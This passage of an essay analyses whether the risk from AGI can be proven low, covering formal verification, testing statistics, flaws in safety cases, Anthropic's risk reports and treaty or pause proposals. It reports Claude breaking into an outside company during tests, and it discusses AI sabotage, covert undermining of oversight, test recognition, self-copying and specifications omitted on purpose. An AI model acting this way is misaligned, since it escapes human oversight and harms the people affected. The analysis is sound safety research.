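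ARIA, a British public research funder, has made the most direct attempt to build the tools. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple directed until Nora Ammann took over. ARIA started the programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that checked those guarantees.

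In November 2025 the programme stopped plans to fund specialised AI for the purpose, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second phase on physical applications, such as energy grids, in favour of cybersecurity. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

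A verified firewall would be valuable and might limit the damage a hostile AI could do. But the guarantee would cover only the firewall's behaviour, not that of the AI that helped to write it. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its theorists are still working on a common mathematical language to describe systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks.

### The model and the world

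A proof can show that a failure has zero probability within a model, but the model may be wrong about the world, and the chance of such an error adds to whatever risk the proof allows. This is true even of the clipped classifier. Its one-line proof covers only numbers, but computers store the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as a special value meaning "not a number", and many standard clipping routines pass that value through unchanged.

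Anthropic's break-ins show the same problem on a larger scale. If engineers had proved that Claude could not reach an outside company, they would probably have assumed that the internet connection was closed. The proof would have been valid, but the connection was open, so the break-ins would still have happened.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger and want world models to allow for more outcomes than are likely to occur. That works well if the uncertainty is limited, as it is for a bridge or a power grid. A model of an AGI's effects would have to cover computers, laboratories, markets and human psychology, including discoveries that only the AGI had made. If the model allowed for everything that might happen, the verifier could prove almost no useful action safe. If it left something out, a capable system with the wrong goal might find that gap. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that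 people can model even social systems precisely, which seems the least plausible step in their proposal.

### Writing "harms no one" as a formula

The specification poses a different problem, because even a perfect model of the world would not determine what counts as harm. One approach compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. But a surgeon's AI that did nothing might let the patient die, and an AI that helped a good business grow might ruin its competitors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but accept that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a definition suited to one setting.

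An AI could try to learn what people want by watching them. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes a theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, even with a rule that favours simple explanations. For example, the same losing chess moves could come from someone trying to win and playing badly or someone trying to lose and playing well. The AI therefore also needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. People also want different things, and results such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting show that no method of combining their rankings has every property that seems fair.

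The containment theorem also assumes a definition of harm, since HaltHarm includes an action that harms people. This makes the theorem more striking, because it would hold even if philosophers had settled what counts as harm. But it also means that the theorem does not address how to define harm, which may be the harder problem in practice.

Narrow specifications avoid much of this trouble. Engineers can state precisely that a program must never send data outside a network or spend more than a fixed sum. Enough guarantees of this kind could block many routes to catastrophe without anyone defining harm. They would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system met its specification.

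### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, the effort of finding proofs was a strong practical objection to guaranteed safe AI, since verifying even a modest program could take experts years. That objection became much weaker in 2026, when AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People do not need to trust the AI that finds such a proof, because a small program, the *kernel*, checks every step. ARIA points out that a kernel is also much harder to cheat than an ordinary software test, because a proof has to cover all cases, not just the ones the testers thought of.

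This progress helps most with software that people designed to be verifiable. Large neural networks are harder to verify. The claim that a network will never do something dangerous may have no proof of manageable length, or may be false, and skill at finding proofs helps in neither case. Ammann's thesis proposes *certificates* for some of these cases. For instance, an AI might find a quantity that always falls as a system runs and reaches its minimum only in a safe state. A checker may then be able to confirm, without following every possible path, that the system will settle in that state. Such methods look promising for a neural network that controls a machine with known physics, but nobody has made them work for an agent with access to the whole internet.

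The two other parts benefit much less. In mathematics, people usually agree on the statement before anyone looks for a proof, but in safety, most of the difficulty is in working out what to prove. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. AI could help with that too, by building models and finding cases that a draft specification gets wrong. But an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to leave out the cases that mattered most to it, and a kernel could not detect the omission, because a proof can be correct even if the specification is incomplete.

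## How low a risk can be shown to be

Developers who cannot prove that an AI system is safe can still test it and estimate how often it will fail. But even if the system passes every test, the results only support the claim that its failure rate is below some level, and that level is far above zero.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true chance of failing each test is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

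(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* tests produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in ten million, Huw Price's standard, takes about 30 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

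AI companies can easily run that many tests. It is harder to make the tests resemble real use and to notice every failure. If testers notice only half the failures, the bound doubles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan missed the January break-in because it relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The later scan of 481 million transcripts began with a filter for signs of internet access, and Claude then examined the 9.2 million that passed. The filter would have missed any failure that left no such sign.

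By the same rule, it would take about 300 years without a global catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 1% a year. Four catastrophe-free years rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%, assuming the systems stayed the same throughout.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Decades ago, aviation engineers faced the problem of showing that a risk was very low. A common requirement for critical flight software is a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testers running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

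Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the wait enough. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and the rest cause failures only rarely. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model to one program's test results and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testing for that means running the software for a long time again. Retraining an AI model is a much larger change than an ordinary bug fix, so test results from one model are weaker evidence about the next.

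Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard to handle, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testing may not reveal the problem. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of continuous testing will probably show no joint failure. Developers who use one AI model to monitor another face the same problem, particularly if they trained both in similar ways.

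Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in terms of what an observer should believe. For someone who starts with no other information, the chance that a system which has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

On its own, a record without failures gives only an even chance that the system will run as long again without one. Other evidence can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from the other evidence. In one example, an observer tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million. The observer would essentially have to believe that before the test began.

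Some software is very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. People learned this by observing many copies in use and could not have established it beforehand. An AI system might likewise be extremely safe even though nobody could show it in advance, so a lack of proof of safety is not evidence of high risk.

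Since 1993, cheaper computing has lowered the failure rate that testing can demonstrate. In principle, ten million copies of a program could accumulate ten billion hours of use in about six weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that testers can now simulate far more use, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the results is right. The break-ins of 2026 support this argument, since they happened in test environments that the testers wrongly believed were closed.

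### A failure nobody can repeat

Existential risk is harder to measure by testing than the risk of flight software failing. Butler and Finelli's test runs until the system fails, so it can't be used when the failure would kill everyone or end human control. Testers can only look for lesser failures and hope to learn something from them about the greater one.

This is reasonable for a bridge, because engineers can load it beyond normal traffic and know that a lighter load puts less strain on it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such measure of stress. It fails on particular combinations of events, which may be no more demanding than others it handles well. Testers also cannot safely give an AI a real chance of taking power, which is the condition that matters most.

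Ord and colleagues suggest that if a model of a risk also predicts smaller, more common disasters, people can test the model by comparing those predictions with what happens. For AI, this works only with theories that predict smaller disasters before an existential one.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Since testing alone cannot establish a very low risk, a claim of one has to rest on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

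*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

A safety assessment supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), the risk if its own reasoning holds. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the assessment. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

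Careful arguments may well fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every flawed paper is retracted. Experts make serious errors even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they expected an explosion of four to eight megatons. It reached fifteen, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

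Particle colliders are the main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year, reasoning that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and the stars have survived. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

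In 2005, after the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case had ignored a selection effect. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would find that theirs had survived even if planet-destroying disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

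This episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts overlook flaws, but the corrected risk was lower than the original one. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw is an upper limit on the extra risk and may be far above the risk itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of an error in the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva at something like one in ten or one in a hundred, whereas a physicist had spoken of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper's figure for error does not mean that the collider had a 1% chance of destroying the Earth.

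The total risk then depends largely on *P*(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. For a collider, this is hard to estimate but probably small, since no established theory predicts a disaster. For a very capable AI, it is the risk that someone would have assigned without the safety argument, which many researchers put at several per cent. If it is 5%, the median in Grace and colleagues' survey, a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed adds a risk of one in 20,000. A one in ten chance, which seems more realistic for a young field, adds one in 200.

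A safety case is more reliable when several independent arguments support it. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The case that black holes from the Geneva collider would be safe had three layers. Any black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should be unable to shed its electric charge, as it would have to do to be dangerous. If that was wrong too, the survival of certain dense stars showed that it could not consume the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis before the collider ran. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for that figure.

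The same formula applies when a catastrophe is assessed to be impossible. *P*(*X* | *A*) is then zero, but the second term does not change.

### Why no honest estimate is exactly zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name *Cromwell's rule* to the advice that people should never assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic does not settle. Oliver Cromwell had begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The reason for the rule lies in Bayes' theorem. To find the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*, a person calculates

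*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*)

If *P*(*H*) is zero, the probability after updating on the evidence is also zero, whatever the evidence is. Lindley's example was the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. Unless someone gives the theory some chance, even one in a million, they cannot change their mind if astronauts come back with cheese.

The rule therefore counts equally against saying that AGI has no chance of causing a catastrophe and being certain that it will. It doesn't support the view that the risk is large. A person could follow the rule and put the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰, though such a figure is hard to defend because the argument for it could be flawed.

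### What other industries accept

Regulators of dangerous technologies do not ask for zero. They set a target for a particular failure, and Littlewood and Strigini give several examples:

| System | Highest acceptable failure probability |
|---|---|
| Critical equipment on civil airliners | One in a billion per hour |
| Safety processor for urban trains | One in a trillion per hour |
| Reactor protection, Sizewell B (UK) | One in ten million each time it has to act |
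| Reactor protection, proposed UK EPR | One in a billion each time it has to act |

Even the aviation figure allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. That risk is tolerable because a crash kills at most several hundred people and investigators can learn from it.

A per-hour target would be much too weak for AI at its present scale of use. If a billion people each used a model for an hour a day, and it exactly met the aviation target, we would expect one catastrophic failure a day. A threshold for existential risk would have to cover all copies of all systems together, as Price's one in ten million is meant to.

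A safety standard can set a target that nobody can verify. Littlewood and Strigini complained that under aviation's rules, software must have a very low failure rate, which is recognised as impossible to demonstrate, and is then certified by some other, insufficient method. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international industrial standard IEC 61508 itself includes a warning that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. Such standards mostly prescribe good practice, which probably makes software safer, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had collected little evidence of how much.

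AI developers use a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. Crossing one calls for stronger precautions. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses whether the model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that it could not. Such a threshold can be useful even without agreement on a probability, but staying below it does not by itself mean that a model meets any standard of risk.

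### Anthropic's risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic attempts to make one for leading AI models in its risk reports. In a pilot report published in October 2025, it found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In August it raised this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

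Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, reconstructs the argument. The risk from each kind of misalignment is a product of three factors, which Anthropic grades in words:

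| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low | Low | Low |

The most important assumption is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. Several of the ratings depend on it, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. This is good reasoning if sabotage would probably leave evidence. But if the assumption is wrong, several ratings are wrong at once, so they do not support one another as the three arguments about black holes did. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests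 more often than it believes.

The argument also appeals to experience with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this sort of evidence. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Ten safe generations of models would give about a 92% chance that the next one is safe. Anthropic has much more evidence than a count of past successes, but the case for a lower risk would have to rest mostly on that other evidence.

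Events in 2026 give some idea of how often such arguments need correction. When Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 very low in February, it did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of that model. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), filters meant to block help with biological weapons had also been off for 11 months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with the company's models, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that another part of the February report had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. None of these mistakes led to a catastrophe, and Anthropic disclosed the first two itself. But several significant corrections to one company's safety arguments within months suggest that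 *P*(not *A*) is currently nearer one in ten than one in a thousand.

Outside review can lower that figure, depending on how much the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the August report alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a report can find faults in its reasoning but cannot tell whether a filter was switched on. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

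"Low" and "very low" are also hard to compare with any standard, because a reader cannot tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a safety claim needs two numbers, the failure rate and the confidence that the true rate is no higher. Anthropic seems to have changed its rating in August mainly because it had become less confident, but it uses a single word to report both.

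### Whether demanding zero would forbid everything

A common reply is that no technology could be shown to have zero risk. Nobody can prove that a new vaccine, a power station or even a dropped pencil has no chance of starting a chain of events that ends the world. If people had to show zero risk first, they could neither act nor refuse to act, since either might lead to disaster.

This is a valid objection to demanding literally zero risk. Ord and colleagues answer it by asking whether a plausible mechanism exists. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would, and the two possibilities cancel out. They do not obviously cancel out for advanced AI, because people have described mechanisms in some detail and experiments have found parts of them in existing models. Critics who think these mechanisms are as fanciful as the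 pencil's have to show where they break down, not just point out that every action carries some risk.

The reply also doesn't work against a threshold above zero. Airliners and reactors have to meet one, and people still fly and use nuclear power. Sometimes the right threshold is lenient. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable machine could still make patients safer because human surgeons make mistakes too. Someone who believed that advanced AI would prevent more catastrophes than it caused could argue for a lenient threshold in the same way, but they would have to estimate how many it would prevent and how many it would cause.

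When engineers cannot show that a system meets its target, Littlewood and Strigini see only a few honest options. Society can use the system with limited confidence in its safety, decide not to use it, or openly accept a less demanding target, at least for the early years. They regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can inform but not settle. Somebody must state a target before it can be openly accepted, and people outside the company cannot work out from a rating of "low" how much risk it is accepting on their behalf.

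## Delaying or banning AGI, and the risk that remains

If nobody ever built AGI, the risk from it would be zero. A ban could guarantee this, unlike proofs and tests, but only if every country complied forever. The most detailed proposals for stopping AI development are for a delay rather than a permanent ban.

### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, so they want to stop well short of it, before AI can automate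 AI research.

The treaty limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed freely |

The upper limit is low enough that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many operations as it would allow. People could keep using existing models, but a stricter limit of 10²³ operations would apply to training them further.

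Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring the chips. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size performs at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms make it possible to build more capable AI with the same chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and think governments could keep track of so few people. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they work, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities, even if that country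 had never signed the treaty.

### A slower route to 2040

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 forecast, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it "a wish list" rather than another prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep improving AI, but slowly, and publish "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

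Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so even the slow route would transform society within about a decade.

Both proposals assume that people will eventually build superintelligence. The treaty would halt progress until certain conditions are met, while Plan A would spread it over more years. Neither would bring the risk to zero, though either might lower it a great deal.

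### How a ban could fail

Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they realize what superintelligence could do for them. The draft is weak here because an executive council must agree by consensus before a suspected site can be inspected. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block inspections of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on spies and threats. A small group using ordinary computers to look for a completely new method would be even harder to find.

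The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has also been falling, by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations today, at that pace it would take fewer than 10²⁴ in just over four years and fewer than 10²² in under nine. The research ban is meant to stop this decline, but a single discovery could undo years of enforcement. The transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

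The draft also assumes that governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, or one that can do much of the work of AI research. If they acted too late, they would have to control how people *run* AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) thinks that AI already speeds up the creation of its successors considerably. Governments may therefore have less time to act than they did when the treaty was drafted.

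A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters first. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea set a precedent when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Even a treaty that worked would eventually end. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Somebody would then build one, and the methods might still fail.

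The total risk therefore has two parts:

total risk = *B* × *D* + (1 − *B*) × *d*

*B* is the chance that the ban breaks down early, *D* is the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *d* is the risk if the ban ends in an orderly way. Suppose that the ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year and that *D* is 20%. If the ban is due to last 20 years, and safety research lowers *d* to 2% in that time, the total risk is about 5%, much lower than 20%. If the ban is due to last 50 years and *d* falls to zero, the total risk is about 8%, because the ban has a 39% chance of breaking down first. These figures are only illustrative, but a longer ban can carry more risk than a shorter one if it is not hard to break.

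A ban on more capable AI would also leave today's systems in use, so people could still misuse them, and the slow collapse that Vredenburgh describes could still happen.

### Surveillance, China and other dangers

The treaty would require governments to track chips, training runs and researchers, and a government could abuse those powers. If training came to need much less computing power, inspectors might even have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is a century away would see the surveillance as a definite harm with little benefit.

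Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is a good argument against an American pause without an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into such a pause. It is a weaker argument against a treaty that also binds China, although the United States would have to give up its lead.

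Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland wants AI companies to pause first, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and to resume slowly if China insists on racing.

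Delay could also leave humanity exposed to other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and other new technologies. On this view, delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to increase it otherwise. A pause might also let unused chips pile up, causing AI to advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

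### Six weeks at Anthropic

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to the statement quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to any incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for slower development.

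Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Both may be right, because a six-week delay could make one company fall behind without much changing when dangerous capabilities arrive, as its rivals keep working.

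Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and Amodei has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested these rules in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the wait applies to every new model, so it delays superintelligence more than a one-time wait of the same length would.

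Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

All these estimates come from one group's view of how AI will progress. If AI speeds up AI research less than the group expects, a given delay in training could matter more.

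### Why rivals may start anyway

Conitzer uses game theory to examine why two companies or countries might both start recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, even if they fear it. In his model, a side that starts a project gains 1, and each project does expected damage *r* to both sides. A side that does not start gains nothing but still suffers *r* if the other side starts.

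The outcome depends on *r* and on whether two projects are more dangerous than one:

| Damage *r* | Two projects do twice the damage | Two projects do no more damage than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between ½ and 1 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

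The case where both sides start and both lose is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Starting is better for each side whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither started. A promise not to start is not enough, because each side would gain by breaking it, so a treaty would need penalties.

The bottom right case seems closer to the argument that AI companies make. If even one project would ruin everyone, and a rival is going to start one, holding back protects nobody and gives up the benefits. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but each may do so because the other will. They might have started lighting candles when these were small and harmless, and continued when only large ones were on sale.

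In that case, neither side wants to start unless it expects the other to, so reliable inspections could be enough, without any threat of bombing. But this depends on both sides seeing the danger. A government that believes *r* is well below 1 will start no matter what it learns about its rival. Conitzer also doubts that anyone understands self-improvement well enough to estimate *r*.

### Risk over centuries

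A ban that works for 50 years may still fail within 1,000. Over periods that long, the total risk depends mainly on whether the yearly risk keeps falling. The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the risk starts at 0.1% a year.

| Yearly risk | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Falls to ½ in the second decade, ⅓ in the third, and so on | 97% | 95% | 0% |
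| Halves every decade | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The first row multiplies 0.999 by itself once for each year. In the middle row, the sum of the risks grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the end, but the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival is still about 89% after a million years. In the last row, the risk is about 1% in the first decade, 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third, and the sum never exceeds 2%. For most practical purposes, a risk that falls slowly is nearly as good as one that falls quickly, and either is far better than a constant risk.

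In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says humanity should aim for *existential security*, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The last row would qualify, but it is very demanding, because the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in a million after a century and about one in a billion after two. A ban whose enforcement never improved would be more like the first row, or worse if training kept getting cheaper.

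David Thorstad, who also criticises the arguments about power-seeking AI, doubts that there is good evidence for expecting risk to fall so far. He shows how much depends on it. Suppose that every century carries the same risk *r* and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The whole future is then worth

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

Eliminating only this century's risk raises the expected value of the future to *v*/*r*. The gain is exactly *v*, the value of one century, whatever the value of *r*. If later centuries stay dangerous, making this one safe does not secure a vast future, because a later disaster will probably prevent it.

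This is a good reply to people who defend a ban by pointing to trillions of future lives. It doesn't justify neglecting the risk, because the one century gained includes the lives of everyone alive today. But it puts supporters of a permanent ban in a difficult position. Bostrom has suggested that superintelligent advisers and settlements in space might permanently reduce the risk. A permanent ban would rule out the advisers, and the settlements might not protect people from AI. Conitzer recalls that Demis Hassabis once pointed out to Elon Musk that AI could follow people to Mars.

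### What safety is worth

Some economists and philosophers think zero risk is the wrong target even if people could reach it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head.

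Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. It also assumes that half of this risk would remain however much was spent, and that spending a whole year's income would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would still leave a risk of 0.67%. Further spending would reduce the risk too little to be worth the money. When Jones drew the uncertain figures at random ten million times, the best share averaged 8.1%, but in 33% of cases the best policy was to spend nothing. In most of those cases, the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

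The model supports spending far more on reducing risk than on trying to eliminate it. But Jones assumes that half the risk cannot be removed and that people will build AI, so the model cannot be used to decide whether they should. The remaining 0.67% risk is also 67,000 times the standard that Huw Price borrows from aviation, so a policy that is efficient by Jones's measure can still leave more risk than an ordinary safety standard allows.

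Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does ask whether and when to build it. Opponents often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the comparison with a patient who needs a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that people who no longer aged would live about 1,400 more. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it now raises life expectancy when

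(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend life by only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. If there is only a 10% chance that it would cure ageing and give people the 1,400 years, and they otherwise live as long as they do now, the limit is still about 77%.

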